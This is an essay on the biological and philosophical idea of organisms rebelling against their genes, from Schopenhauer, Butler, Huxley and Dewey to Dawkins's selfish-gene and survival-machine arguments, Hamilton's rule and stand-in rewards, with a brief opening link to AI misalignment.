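# Organisms against their genes: the idea of rebellion in biology and philosophy before writing on AI risk

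## Genes, organisms and three meanings of rebellion

In evolutionary biology and philosophy, rebellion against the genes is the idea that an organism, though a product of natural selection, can act in ways that do not help its genes to spread. The zoologist Richard Dawkins popularized the phrase. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) described animals as machines that preserve genes, but ended the last chapter of the original edition with this sentence: "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators."

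The idea of rebellion is older than any knowledge of genes. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley wrote versions of it in the nineteenth century, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Keith Stanovich developed it further after Dawkins. Most of these texts predate the first sustained writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, which began around 2000, although there were isolated warnings earlier. Stanovich's book *The Robot's Rebellion* appeared in 2004, after that writing had begun, but it came out of the psychology of reasoning.

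The dates matter because writers on AI now worry about a similar gap between a maker's aims and a product's behaviour. *Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of goals its designers did not intend, which is close to how *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states the problem. Some authors apply the word to a system's goals and others to its behaviour, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds that both uses involve something unintended or undesirable from a human perspective.

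### Genes and survival machines

Organisms inherit DNA, a long molecule made of four kinds of unit. The order of these units serves as instructions for making proteins and, indirectly, bodies. Human DNA comes in 23 pairs of chromosomes, with one member of each pair from each parent. A gene is a stretch of DNA, though biologists differ on how long. On one common definition, it is the part that codes for a single protein chain. Dawkins preferred a definition from the biologist George Williams, in which a gene is any portion of a chromosome that could last for enough generations to serve as a unit of natural selection.

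Shorter pieces of a chromosome tend to last longer. When a body makes sperm or eggs, the two chromosomes of a pair exchange matching pieces, which is called crossing over. Dawkins assumed, for simplicity, that each chromosome undergoes one such exchange each time, at a random point. A piece half as long as the chromosome then has a 50 per cent chance of breaking up in any generation. A piece one-hundredth as long has a 1 per cent chance, so it survives for about a hundred generations on average, while a whole chromosome lasts for one. The body that carries the chromosome is just as temporary, since each child gets a new mixture. Only short stretches of DNA persist, as copies, over evolutionary time.

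*Alleles* are alternative versions of a gene that can occupy the same place on a chromosome. A person carries at most two at any one place, while the population may contain many. Natural selection happens when alleles affect bodies differently and those effects change how many copies of each reach later generations. An allele that makes legs slightly longer may spread among animals that run from predators, but it would become rarer among moles, because long legs are a handicap for them.

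No gene makes a leg by itself. Dawkins compared the effect of a gene to that of nitrate on wheat. Nitrate alone cannot produce a wheat plant, but other things being equal, wheat grows bigger with it than without it. Similarly, "a gene for long legs" means a gene that makes legs longer than its rival allele would have made them, and "a gene for altruism" can be read the same way. On this reading, upbringing and circumstance can still have a large influence, and Dawkins called it a fallacy to suppose that inherited traits must be fixed. So, at least at this level, it is consistent to hold that genes influence a desire and that a person need not act on it.

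Dawkins uses the more general word *replicator* for anything that gives rise to copies and whose nature affects how many copies there are. The gene is the main example. Replicators succeed by lasting, copying quickly and copying accurately. If one kind of molecule copies itself every hour and another every week, the first will soon outnumber the second, even if the second lasts longer.

On this view, an organism is a *survival machine* or *vehicle*, which genes build and which preserves and spreads them. "A monkey is a machine that preserves genes up trees," Dawkins wrote, and oak trees and bacteria are survival machines too. To explain how single genes can succeed or fail even though it is whole bodies that live or die, he used an analogy in which oarsmen stand for genes and boats for bodies. A rowing coach shuffles the candidates into new crews every day and races the crews against each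 other. One race is weak evidence of any one oarsman's ability, because he may have had poor companions or a bad wind, but over several weeks the better oarsmen turn up more often in winning boats.

Dawkins defined selfishness and altruism by effects. Behaviour is altruistic if it raises another's chances of survival at the expense of one's own, whatever the motive. A selfish gene is one whose effects increase its own numbers at the expense of its alleles, and Dawkins conceded that it is a tautology that such genes tend to survive. Genes have no wants or plans, so saying that they are "trying" to multiply is shorthand for saying that the genes that exist now tend to be those whose effects multiplied them. Likewise, a gene's *interest* is whatever would increase the number of its copies in later generations.

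In *Gene-juggling* (1979), the philosopher Mary Midgley objected that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous. When Hooper asked biologists about *The Selfish Gene* fifty years on, in *Cinquant’anni di egoismo* (2026), Arvid Ågren judged that the gene's-eye view largely holds up and that the trouble is often over what "selfish" means. That seems right about the biology, but Midgley's point also bears on rebellion. Literal rebels defy somebody who gives orders, and genes give none, so "rebellion" is also a figure of speech, and claims about it must be put in literal terms before anyone can test them.

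### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

A person's genes can spread through relatives as well as children, because brothers, sisters, nieces, nephews and cousins carry many of the same genes. Defining rebellion as having fewer children than possible is therefore too simple.

The older mathematical theory of selection could account for parental care, but not for an animal that helps relatives other than its descendants to its own disadvantage. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, the biologist W. D. Hamilton (1963) imagined an allele G that causes some kind of altruism and a rival allele g that does not. G spreads if the behaviour benefits G, even if it harms the animal performing it. For this to happen, the recipient must be a relative, with a better than average chance of carrying G, and the benefit must be large enough.

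The next year, Hamilton's *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964) gave the full model and named the quantity that selection tends to increase. *Inclusive fitness* is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, through those of its relatives. The calculation starts with the individual's offspring, removes the effects of neighbours' help or harm, and adds the individual's effects on others' reproduction, each multiplied by the relatedness of the other party. An uncle's inclusive fitness therefore doesn't include nieces he did nothing to help raise.

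For altruism the calculation reduces to a short inequality, now known as Hamilton's rule. A gene for a helpful act can spread if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *r* is their relatedness, with cost and benefit both in offspring. For full siblings *r* is 0.5. Any given gene in one sibling came from one of the parents, and that parent had an even chance of passing a copy to the other sibling as well. For half-siblings the figure is 0.25, and for first cousins 0.125.

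Suppose that an animal gives up one offspring to help a full sibling. Then *c* = 1, and the rule requires 0.5 × *b* > 1, so the sibling must gain more than two offspring. The helper's inclusive fitness rises by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 if the sibling gains three, stays the same if it gains two, and falls by 0.5 if it gains one. Counting gene copies gives the same result. Each of the helper's own offspring has a one-in-two chance of carrying a given gene of the helper's, and each of the sibling's has a one-in-four chance. Giving up one offspring therefore means losing half a copy on average, and the sibling needs two extra offspring to make up for it.

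*r* measures how far a relative's chance of carrying the gene exceeds that of a random member of the population. The fact that all humans share nearly all their DNA sequence therefore doesn't make *r* close to 1 for everybody, or mean that selection should favour kindness to all. In Hamilton's terms, helping favours G only if the genes it adds to the population's stock contain a higher concentration of G than the stock already does. Help spread evenly over everyone doesn't raise G's frequency.

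The rule is also an approximation. Hamilton's derivation assumes slow selection and, for the main results, random mating. Field biologists have found its terms hard to measure. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, noted that few tests had been done, especially in vertebrates that help to raise others' young. Their long-term study of these small birds found that helpers survive less well because of the care they give, which is a cost of the kind the inequality includes.

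Childlessness alone proves little about whether someone has rebelled against their genes. A woman who forgoes having one child, and whose help lets her sister raise three more than she otherwise would have, has acted in her genes' interest. If the same sacrifice lets her sister raise only one more, she has acted against that interest. To tell whether someone has acted against their genes, we need to know how many children they gave up and how many more their relatives raised as a result, and these numbers are seldom available.

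### Why an animal eats, and what it wants

A bird can satisfy Hamilton's rule without any notion of relatedness, perhaps by feeding whatever chicks are in a familiar nest. Biologists therefore distinguish the evolutionary reason for a trait from the immediate causes of the behaviour. *Tinbergen’s four questions* (Nesse, 2018) traces this distinction to the biologist Ernst Mayr and its fuller form to the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who in 1963 divided each side in two. The immediate causes include how the trait works and how it develops in the individual, while the evolutionary explanation covers its history in the lineage and how it has affected fitness.

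Hunger has several compatible explanations. The mechanism is that an empty stomach and falling energy reserves trigger signals to the brain, and the animal feels an urge to eat. This urge takes shape as the animal grows and learns which things are food. Its ancestors had similar urges, and those that looked for food when reserves ran low left more offspring than those that did not. Only the account of the mechanism includes a motive, which is to get food. A hungry fox wants to eat a vole, not to make more copies of its genes, and the same is true of a hungry person who understands genetics.

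*Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* describes two camps that disagree about how human cooperation evolved but agree that ultimate and proximate explanations should be kept separate. Confusing the two leads to the familiar error of supposing that people secretly want whatever their wants evolved to bring about.

Sweetness, warmth and sexual pleasure are *stand-in rewards*, which an organism is built to seek because seeking them used to go together with the survival of its genes. That link can fail in a new environment. *Extraordinary siblings* qualifies even the textbook principle that selection builds an organism to maximise fitness with the phrase "in its ancestral environments". Where the environment has stayed much the same, the motive and the evolutionary reason can differ completely without any conflict. A fox that eats a vole out of hunger, with no thought of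 offspring, still does what would spread its genes. Acting on a motive that isn't about genes is therefore not enough to count as rebellion.

### Three senses of rebellion

The standard example of rebellion is birth control. Dawkins wrote that brains can rebel against their genes, and gave the example of people who choose to have fewer children than they could. *Rebellion*, a short post on the website of the novelist Arnon Grunberg, quotes another line from Dawkins's book, in which he describes contraception as rebellion "in a small way". The example is good, but it combines at least three different things.

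*Stand-in failure* occurs when an organism pursues a stand-in reward in a situation where that reward no longer serves its genes. For most of human history sex often led to children, so a desire for sex was enough to produce them. A couple who use contraceptives still get the pleasure of sex, but they don't pass on their genes. They need not have any view about children or genes for this to happen. Dawkins gave another example, saccharin, which satisfies a built-in liking for sweetness but has no food value.

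*Independent goals* are an organism's own aims that can conflict with its genes' interest. For example, a woman might take the pill because she is training to be a surgeon and having a baby now would end the training. She is deliberately preventing births for the sake of another goal, and if one method failed, she would look for another. Her ambition may well have an evolutionary history, perhaps as a taste for status that once led people to have more surviving children. It is still her aim, and it can continue to guide her when it no longer has that effect.

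*Reflective override* goes a step further, in that a person examines an evolved desire and decides not to act on it. The same woman may strongly want a child, ask herself whether that is a good enough reason to have one, and conclude that it is not. This requires the ability to judge one's own desires. Dawkins's closing appeal to "conscious foresight" is about something of this kind, but the earlier remarks about saccharine are not.

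All three descriptions can apply to the same woman taking the pill. She likes sex, she wants to be a surgeon, and she has thought about her wish for a baby and decided not to act on it. But the descriptions don't always apply together. Someone who has never wanted a child has no such wish to override, though the pill still separates sex from reproduction for that person.

The descriptions are independent, so each needs its own evidence. A preference for saccharin over plain water is evidence of stand-in failure, but any animal with a sense of taste could show it, and it does not indicate whether the animal can think about its cravings. Figures on family size record births, not the reasons for them. They also do not settle whether parents of small families lose out genetically, because a few well-provided children might leave more grandchildren than many poor ones. Checking this requires data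 on later generations. Evidence of independent goals would require people to keep pursuing an aim by changing their methods, even when doing so actually leaves fewer copies of their genes.

Experiments in which people suppress a first impulse come closest to showing reflective override. But an impulse may come more from habit than from evolution, and suppressing it may help the person's genes spread. A dieter who craves cake, considers the craving and refuses has clearly overridden an evolved desire, but may live longer and raise more children as a result.

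## Moral essays before the gene: Schopenhauer, Butler and Huxley

Nineteenth-century writers on this theme drew on introspection, plays and novels, natural history and newspaper stories. They had no experiments on suppressed impulses and no theory of genes, but Schopenhauer, the novelist Samuel Butler and Huxley still developed the idea surprisingly well. Reflection of this kind can show that an idea is coherent and fits familiar experience, but not how often people manage to resist an evolved desire or whether fewer of their genes survive when they do.

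### Schopenhauer's deceived lovers

Schopenhauer set out his theory of love in 1844, fifteen years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, in "Metaphysics of Sexual Love", a chapter of his main work, *The World as Will and Representation*. He held in that work that a blind striving, which he called the will, lies behind everything we perceive. In living things it appears as a *will to live*, which continues through the species while individuals die.

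Schopenhauer's argument about love starts from the claim that individuals are so egoistic that only their own ends reliably move them. Producing the next generation requires sacrifices that no one would make just for the good of the species. Nature, as he put it, therefore implants an illusion that makes what is good only for the species look to the individual like a good for himself. He called this illusion instinct. An insect that searches for the one place where its eggs will thrive acts as if it had their future in mind, though it has no idea of it. He added that humans could understand the purpose but would not pursue it eagerly enough if it meant sacrificing their own interests, so they need the illusion too.

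Schopenhauer's main evidence was how choosy lovers are. He thought the physical pleasure was much the same whoever the partner was, so a man who wanted only pleasure would have no reason to fix on one woman, let alone ruin himself for her. The choosiness makes sense if the choice is really about the child. In his view, lovers prefer youth and health because young, healthy partners are more likely to produce healthy children, and they prefer partners whose peculiarities cancel out their own, as when a short man falls for a tall woman. Afterwards the lover is disappointed to find that he has gained nothing another partner could not have given him, and that he was "the dupe of the species".

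Some of this evidence is very weak. Schopenhauer answered the quip that passionate love is like a ghost, which everyone talks about and no one has seen, by arguing that poets could not have held readers' interest for so long with something unreal. He also believed that children inherit their character from the father and their intellect from the mother, citing a list of famous families. When a son did not fit, as the wicked emperor Commodus did not fit his father Marcus Aurelius, Schopenhauer suspected the mother of adultery, so no pedigree could count against his theory.

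The inference from choosiness is better, but it shows only that lovers want something more particular than physical relief. It doesn't show that they want it for the sake of a child, since people are choosy about their friends as well. The theory of natural selection later explained the link between attraction and reproduction without a cosmic will, since people attracted to healthy and fertile partners would tend to leave more descendants. Schopenhauer thought desire preserves the type of the species, but on this explanation it need not, because a gene can spread through effects that do the species no good.

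A lover who falls for the illusion and has a child is obeying rather than rebelling, because the pleasure, a stand-in reward, has served its purpose. But Schopenhauer saw that the reward and the purpose could diverge. He noted that a man under the illusion often abhors the idea of a child and would like to prevent one, as in most illicit affairs. He also described a blowfly that lays its eggs in an arum flower instead of rotting meat because the flower smells of carrion. This is a clear case of a stand-in failing, which he could describe without a theory of evolution.

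Rebellion proper begins with what Schopenhauer called the denial of the will to live. Each birth, he argued, starts all the want and suffering of life over again in another person. He called lovers who exchange secret glances "traitors" because they prolong a misery that would otherwise soon end. A person who understands this can voluntarily give up sex. He thought this was rare and painful, but that it restored the calm of a creature with only its own life to look after. In a more complete form of denial, the person refuses to will at all. Schopenhauer compared the result to the Buddhist Nirvana and thought that people could say only what it is not.

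Schopenhauer's ascetic refuses the will to live, and refuses to have children only because they would continue it. This is reflective override of one of the strongest human desires, but hardly a case of independent goals, because the ascetic wants to be rid of plans, whereas the surgeon in training who takes the pill is protecting one.

Schopenhauer doubted that argument could bring anyone to this refusal. He remarked that if rational considerations could do anything against passionate love, his own theory should, but he then quoted a Roman comic poet who said that reason cannot govern a thing that has no reason in it. It is also unclear who does the refusing, because if the will is a person's innermost nature, no separate self is left to oppose it. Schopenhauer answered that the will is free to turn against itself, so refusal is still possible but no longer resembles a subject defying a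 ruler.

### Butler's hen and Weismann's germ cells

Butler contributed a single remark, which WIST (2009), a website of quotations, gives as "A hen is only an egg's way of making another egg" and places in the eighth chapter of his *Life and Habit* (1878). It reverses most people's view that the hen is the real animal and the egg is her means of reproducing. Logically, the reversal proves nothing, because hens and eggs alternate indefinitely and an egg is equally a hen's way of making another hen. The remark becomes a claim about biology only if there is some reason to begin with the egg.

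The German biologist August Weismann supplied one in the following years. He distinguished the germ cells, which produce eggs and sperm, from the body cells, which form muscle, bone and brain and die with the animal. A fertilised egg gives rise to both kinds. But changes in the body cells, Weismann argued, do not alter the hereditary material in the germ cells, so a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built up at the forge, and nothing a hen learns changes the hereditary material in her eggs. On his theory the line of descent runs from germ cell to germ cell, and each body is a side branch. Weismann cut the tails off several generations of mice, and their young still grew tails of full length. This tested only injuries, and a habit might conceivably have behaved differently.

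Butler would not have welcomed this support, because he thought of heredity as a kind of memory that turns the habits of ancestors into the instincts of their descendants. That would require the body to influence the germ cells, which Weismann denied. The separation between body and germ cells is also less clear in plants, whose flowers grow from shoots that earlier made leaves, but it holds well enough in animals like hens. If we replace the egg with the stretches of DNA inside it, Butler's joke comes very close to Dawkins's description of the body as a survival machine for genes.

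Nobody rebels in Butler's remark, in any of the three senses. The hen has no aims in it that could conflict with the egg's, and the egg has aims only in the shorthand sense in which genes have an "interest". But the remark does describe the relationship that later writers imagined breaking down, in which the active creature is the means by which the inert thing inside it continues. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler had already imagined machines that evolve until they surpass the people who made them. He probably connected the two ideas, since both reverse the usual ranking of maker and product, but the resemblance alone does not establish that he did.

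### Huxley's garden

Huxley knew the distinction between germ and body. In a note to his 1893 public lecture "Evolution and Ethics", he described how one part of the growing germ becomes the body and perishes, while another part changes little and carries on the life of the species. He compared the whole line to the runner of a strawberry plant, which can go on growing while the plants it puts out live and die. But he drew no moral from the distinction. The opponent in his essay is the whole process of evolution, and he explained the conflict by describing a garden.

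In the *Prolegomena* to *Evolution and Ethics*, Huxley (1894) called the natural course of change throughout the universe the *cosmic process*. Among living things, its main feature is the struggle for existence. Plants and animals vary, their conditions favour some variants over others, and all multiply faster than their means of support, so hundreds compete for room for one. The survivors are the fittest only in the sense that they suit the conditions of the time. Huxley pointed out in the lecture that if the climate cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens.

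A few years before Huxley wrote, people had walled off a patch of wild downland near his house, cleared it and planted it with species from elsewhere. A gardener there reverses almost every part of the wild process. He limits the number of plants, gives each enough space and food, and shelters them from frost. He changes the conditions to suit the plants, whereas selection in the wild favours the plants that suit the conditions. He can still improve the plants by keeping the varieties he likes and discarding the rest, which is how wild kale became cabbage. But Huxley wrote that without continued work, weeds, animals and weather would destroy everything except the foundations of the walls within a century or two.

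Huxley opposed breeding people the way a gardener breeds plants. He imagined a colony whose all-powerful administrator gets rid of the sick, the weak and the surplus infants, and rejected the scheme for two reasons. Nobody could look at a hundred children under fourteen and pick out the future good citizens, and people who got used to such culling would lose the sympathy that holds a society together. That leaves the gardener's other task, improving the conditions in which people live.

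Huxley called the growth of this sympathy into conscience the *ethical process*. He traced it to the affection between parents and children during a long infancy, the human habit of catching other people's feelings, and fear of their disapproval. People learn to judge themselves as others judge them, and the resulting conscience restrains the self-assertion that every child inherits from ancestors who could not have survived without it. The lecture concludes that moral progress depends on combating the cosmic process, not on imitating it or running away from it. By running away, Huxley meant the ascetic philosophies of India and Greece. One of these, as he described it, taught people to stop serving as instruments of evolution by extinguishing their desires. Huxley regarded this teaching, which is close to Schopenhauer's refusal, as desertion.

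In Huxley's account, man rebels against weeds and frost, and also against his own inherited self-assertion. Huxley described man as facing "cosmic forces, whose ends are not his ends, without and within himself". The gardener has independent goals because he works towards his own standard of use or beauty. A citizen shows reflective override when he notices an urge to grab what he wants and decides against it.

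Yet Huxley's account gives reflection a smaller role than his call to combat suggests. He said that sympathy usually arises by reflex and sometimes against our will, and that fear of other people's opinion restrains us more than fear of the law. A man who is too ashamed to steal his neighbour's purse may only be following one evolved disposition instead of another.

It is also doubtful that he leaves fewer copies of his genes as a result. Huxley himself thought that, other things being equal, the most orderly and loyal tribe would outlast its rivals. A considerate man may help relatives who carry his genes, or just avoid being executed, and so leave more copies of them than a ruthless man does. Huxley was opposing ruthless competition, not the spread of one's genes. He came nearest to opposing that when he wrote about reproduction, the serpent in his colonial Eden. None of the colonists in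 his story chooses to have fewer children, and the better the administrator does his job, the faster they multiply, until there are too many of them and the struggle returns.

### Dewey's reply: the gardener is part of nature

The critic Leslie Stephen responded within months of the lecture, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893). Huxley had proposed to pit the small world of human beings against the universe, and Stephen feared that human beings would lose. A more basic question is whether the two are opposed at all, since evolution produced the gardener and it seems odd to say that gardening opposes evolution.

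Huxley's answer in the *Prolegomena* was that one part of nature can oppose another. He agreed that human beings, morals included, are as much a product of the cosmic process as the humblest weed, but wrote that if logic forbids such opposition, he was sorry for logic. When a man tries to break a piece of string by pulling on both ends, his arms draw their energy from the same source and still pull against each other. A bridge, likewise, is a product of nature working through engineers, and every wind and tide wears it down a little.

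The American philosopher John Dewey knew this answer but was not satisfied with it. He agreed that moral life involves constant struggle, but thought Huxley had located it in the wrong place. In a reply also titled *Evolution and Ethics*, Dewey (1898) argued that the gardener uses one part of nature to control another. The imported plants are foreign to that plot but not to the wider world in which people live, and the light and water they need are natural too.

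Dewey treated fitness in the same way. The conditions a person must now fit include society, with its habits and ideals, so he claimed that the people fittest under *all* the existing conditions are also the ethically best. He imagined an early tribe debating whether to kill its sick and aged to do better in war. Its leader says no, because caring for them will teach the tribe foresight and loyalty, which will make it stronger than its enemies. In this example, kindness helps the tribe in the struggle for existence, which Huxley thought kindness opposed.

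Dewey also treats inherited impulses as raw material rather than an enemy. They are neither good nor bad until training gives them a direction, and courage and patience draw on the same self-assertion as greed. He wrote that a man who regarded his animal inheritance as evil in itself would have only one logical course, to seek Nirvana. Taken literally, Huxley's language would therefore lead to the same escape that Schopenhauer recommended. For Dewey, the real tension is between impulses that suited past conditions and the demands of present ones. When animals first lived on land, they had to change their relation to water, but they could hardly turn against it. People can make such adjustments with foresight, while other animals make them by chance.

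This is a better description than Huxley's. In the lecture Huxley said that virtue is opposed "in all respects" to what brings success in the struggle for existence, but his own remarks about loyal tribes contradict this. Dewey also pointed out that Huxley said the struggle had practically ended within civilised societies, yet treated it as a powerful enemy that morality must go on fighting. Talk of an enemy suggests that people must defeat their inherited impulses, but many of those impulses only need a new use.

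Huxley's string analogy holds despite the criticism. Things with a common origin can work against each other, as a gardener works against weeds though both are part of nature. Likewise, even if genes built the brain that decides against having a child, that decision can leave fewer copies of them.

Dewey's alternative standard of goodness is weaker than his objection. In a police state where informers prosper and honest people go to prison, the informers fit the social conditions very well, but that doesn't make them good. Dewey could reply that fitness includes readiness for change, since he held that someone fitted only to the present will go under. But such states can last for generations, and we can condemn their informers without waiting for them to collapse. Huxley's separate argument about justification therefore stands. He said that the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist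 does, so evolution may explain both without giving any reason to prefer one. The biologist George Williams, who revived the essay in 1988, went further and called the cosmic process immoral, where Huxley had treated it as indifferent to morals.

The two men also differ over the kind of rebellion involved. An impulse that suited the past but now misfires resembles stand-in failure, although Dewey judged the misfire by the needs of society, not by the survival of genes. Correcting it takes something like reflective override. On Dewey's account, though, a person who does this is using some inherited capacities to change how other inherited capacities work, not defying nature.

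## Why genes must program in advance: Dawkins's engineering argument

Huxley and Dewey agreed that people can restrain or redirect the impulses they inherit, but neither explained why natural selection would give any animal that much discretion. Dawkins offered an explanation, drawn mostly from engineering, in "The Gene Machine", the fourth chapter of *The Selfish Gene*. Genes act too slowly to respond to dangers and opportunities as they arise, so they must influence behaviour in advance. The less predictable an animal's life is, the more the animal has to work out for itself.

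### Machines with goals

Plants can do without nerves because they live without moving about. Animals have muscles, and a muscle is useful only if it contracts at the right moment. Jaws, for example, should close when there is something between them to bite. Sense organs and nerves control the timing, and in a sea anemone they act on the muscles fairly directly. A brain with a memory lets events from the distant past affect what the muscles do now.

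An animal searching for food seems to have an aim. Dawkins wanted a sense of "aim" that didn't involve consciousness, and he found one in the governor that James Watt used on steam engines. The engine spins a pair of balls on hinged arms. When it runs faster, the arms swing up and close the steam valve, so the engine slows. When it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens. Engineers call this negative feedback, in which a device measures the gap between its present state and a set state, and works harder the larger the gap is. Dawkins defined a machine's goal as the state to which it tends to return, which for the governor is a particular speed.

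That definition alone is too broad, since a marble in a bowl also tends to return to the bottom. The fuller description excludes the marble, which has nothing to measure how far it is from the bottom. It includes a guided missile, which follows a target's twists and turns so well that an onlooker might wrongly suspect it had a human pilot. Dawkins thought people often make the mistake of assuming that whoever designs a machine must also be steering it.

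### The chess program

His main example of the mistake was the claim that computers do not really play chess because they only do what an operator tells them. In 1976 the best programs played like good amateurs. Their programmers could not move the pieces during a game, because that would have been cheating. They also could not list a good reply to every position, or have the machine follow every line of play to its end, because there are more possible games than atoms in the galaxy.

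The programmer can state the rules compactly. For instance, a bishop's new coordinates are its old ones with the same number added to or subtracted from each. The programmer can also include advice, such as not to leave the king unguarded. After that, the program must play without help. Chess programs have since become stronger than every grandmaster, and most of their programmers could not suggest a better move even if the rules allowed it.

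Dawkins held that genes influence behaviour in the same indirect way. They affect how a nervous system develops, and then they "can only sit passively inside". In this chapter the organism decides while its genes are passive, although Coyne (2026), in *Nathaniel Comfort’s misguided take on The Selfish Gene at 50*, quotes a historian's complaint about "the passivity of the organism" in Dawkins's book.

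### Andromeda and the time lag

Dawkins retold *A for Andromeda*, a science-fiction novel by Fred Hoyle and John Elliot, to explain why genes do not control organisms from moment to moment. In the novel, a civilisation 200 light-years away wants to spread its culture. A radio message to Earth and its reply would take 400 years, so conversation is hopeless. The Andromedans instead repeatedly broadcast one long message containing coded instructions for building and programming a giant computer. People on Earth receive and decode the message, build the computer and run the program. The computer nearly becomes a dictator before the hero destroys it with an axe.

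The Andromedans could not control the computer from moment to moment, or even know that anyone had built it. They had to put all their instructions in the message, and because they did not know which world would receive it, the program had to gather local information and act on it. Dawkins compared the brain to this computer. He added that genes resemble both the Andromedans and the message, since a gene is itself the instruction.

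The story illustrates delegation well but rebellion poorly. As Dawkins tells it, the Andromedans' intentions were not entirely kind, so a computer that tries to take over the Earth may be doing exactly what they wanted, even though they cannot control it. The time lag explains why genes cannot steer an animal, but it takes a further argument to show that the animal's aims could conflict with the genes' interest.

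Genes act by controlling which proteins cells make, and building an embryo in this way takes months. An owl's attack on a mouse takes seconds at most. The gap is even larger if we consider how long natural selection takes to change the genes themselves, because that happens only as bodies reproduce or fail to. With a human generation of 25 years and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the calculation is:

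25 years ≈ 789 million seconds

789 million ÷ 0.2 ≈ 3.9 billion

A person could therefore react about four billion times during a single round of reproduction.

The figure of four billion applies only to selection. Genes also act within a living body, where cells switch them on and off throughout life and nerve cells make new proteins to store a long-term memory. If such a response takes ten minutes, it is 3,000 times slower than a 0.2-second reaction. That is still far too slow to save the mouse, and the response does not rewrite the DNA the mouse inherited. Dawkins's argument requires only that genes respond too slowly for the emergency, which is true of both selection and gene switching.

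### From white fur to a list of rewards

The simplest way to prepare a body for its future is to build in a fixed trait. Dawkins credited the zoologist J. Z. Young with observing that genes have to do something like predicting. Polar bear genes "predict" cold and snow by producing a thick white coat. They do so because bears with such coats survived in the past, and no thought is involved. If the Arctic turned into a tropical desert within a bear's lifetime, the prediction would be wrong and the bear would die, along with its copies of the genes.

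A fixed trait works well when conditions hardly vary, but the best decision often depends on circumstances. An animal that goes to a water-hole risks meeting a predator, and one that stays away will eventually die of thirst. It might do best to wait until it is very thirsty and take one long drink, or to take quick gulps while running past, depending on how the local predators hunt. Dawkins described the animal as a gambler. It does not have to calculate anything, as long as animals whose brains tended to make good bets left more descendants.

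Learning deals with more of this variety. Dawkins imagined genes supplying a list of rewards (a sweet taste, orgasm, mild temperature, a smiling child) and a list of punishments (pain, nausea, an empty stomach, a screaming child). They also supply a rule to repeat whatever led to a reward and avoid repeating whatever led to a punishment. Such an animal can learn to open a particular cupboard for honey even though none of its ancestors ever saw a cupboard. This method needs far fewer built-in rules and copes with changes that no fixed trait could have matched in detail.

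Dawkins pointed out that the lists still depend on predictions. Sweetness is a good reward only if sweet things are usually nourishing, and orgasm only if it usually comes from copulation. He named three cases that such a list does not cover: saccharine, masturbation, and the dangers of overeating sugar where it is unnaturally plentiful. In 1976 he described these stand-in failures as a predictable drawback of a method that normally works.

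The cost is easy to put into numbers. Let *p* be the chance that a sweet thing is good to eat, *b* the benefit to the animal's genes when it is, and *c* the cost when it isn't. The average value of the rule "eat what is sweet" is

*V* = *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

Suppose *b* and *c* are both 10 units. Where nine in ten sweet things are ripe fruit, *p* = 0.9 and *V* = 9 − 1 = 8, so a taste for sweetness will tend to spread. Where only three in ten do any good, *p* = 0.3 and *V* = 3 − 7 = −4. The animal has the same tongue, follows the same rule and enjoys its food just as much in both places.

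The result also depends on how much harm a mistake does. The rule has a net benefit whenever *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*), which in this example is 0.5. If a mistake does only 2 units of harm, then even at *p* = 0.3 the value is 3 − 1.4 = 1.6, and the taste still helps the genes although it misleads the animal most of the time. Eating saccharine is probably a low-harm mistake of this kind. Excess sugar is different because sugar does contain energy, so the first spoonful may help a hungry person and the twentieth may harm the same person an hour later. Showing that a reward now works against the genes requires adding up its gains and losses, not just finding cases in which it misfires.

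Dawkins compared this kind of learning with chess programs that improved with practice. These programs had a small random element in their choices, and after each win they gave slightly more weight to the tactics that had preceded it. A chess program is rewarded for winning, which is what its programmer wants, and it gets the result within hours. But an animal that tried to learn in the same way from the number of its descendants would get very few results, and they would come too late for it to tell which meals had helped, so it needs rewards that come sooner.

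The economist Arthur Robson gave this a mathematical form in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001). He considered a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds, and showed that individuals can adapt quickly to odds they have never met if they have a simple rule of thumb and a built-in scale of value derived from expected offspring. They need no beliefs about probability, which fits Dawkins's picture of an animal that just repeats what it liked.

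### Simulation

One drawback of learning by trial and error is that some errors are fatal. A general can compare plans of attack without fighting a battle for each one, by moving toy tanks about on a map or having a computer simulate the battle. The model need not look like the thing it represents, since a computer can store a map as a list of towns and their coordinates. Dawkins suggested that people do something similar when they imagine the results of several choices, using a rough model of the few things that seem to matter. This is quicker and safer than trying each choice.

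Dawkins guessed that consciousness arises when a brain's model of the world becomes so complete that it has to include the brain's owner. This explanation did not satisfy him, because it raises the question of whether there must also be a model of the model. A creature that can picture itself has part of what reflective override requires. But someone can imagine himself running from a lion without asking whether his fear is a good reason to run.

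Simulation also needs a standard for choosing among the imagined futures. If that standard is still the list of rewards, better foresight can make stand-in failure worse. A fox eats the sweet berries it finds, while people have used a great deal of planning to satisfy the same taste, clearing forests to plant sugar cane, building refineries and shipping sugar across oceans. Foresight also lets a couple see that sex would lead to a child and prevent it, which a fox cannot do.

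### A single instruction

Dawkins called genes the policy-makers and brains the executives, but he thought brains had taken over more and more of the policy decisions as they developed. He wrote that the logical conclusion of this trend, which no species had yet reached, would be for genes to give the survival machine a single instruction: "do whatever you think best to keep us alive".

"Us" in the instruction has to mean the genes. An animal that thought it meant its own body would avoid pregnancy, which is dangerous. An animal that understood the instruction would have children when that helped the genes survive, give up having them when a sister's children would gain enough, and care about food and warmth only as means to these ends. It would eat saccharine only if that somehow helped its descendants or relatives.

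Dawkins's remark that brains can rebel by limiting births comes shortly before this passage, and he presented both ideas as part of the same gradual emancipation of survival machines from their "ultimate masters". The two ideas fit together less well than that suggests. An animal with the single instruction would be free to choose any method, but its only aim would be the one its genes gave it. It would obey its genes completely, using contraception only when having fewer children now meant more surviving relatives later.

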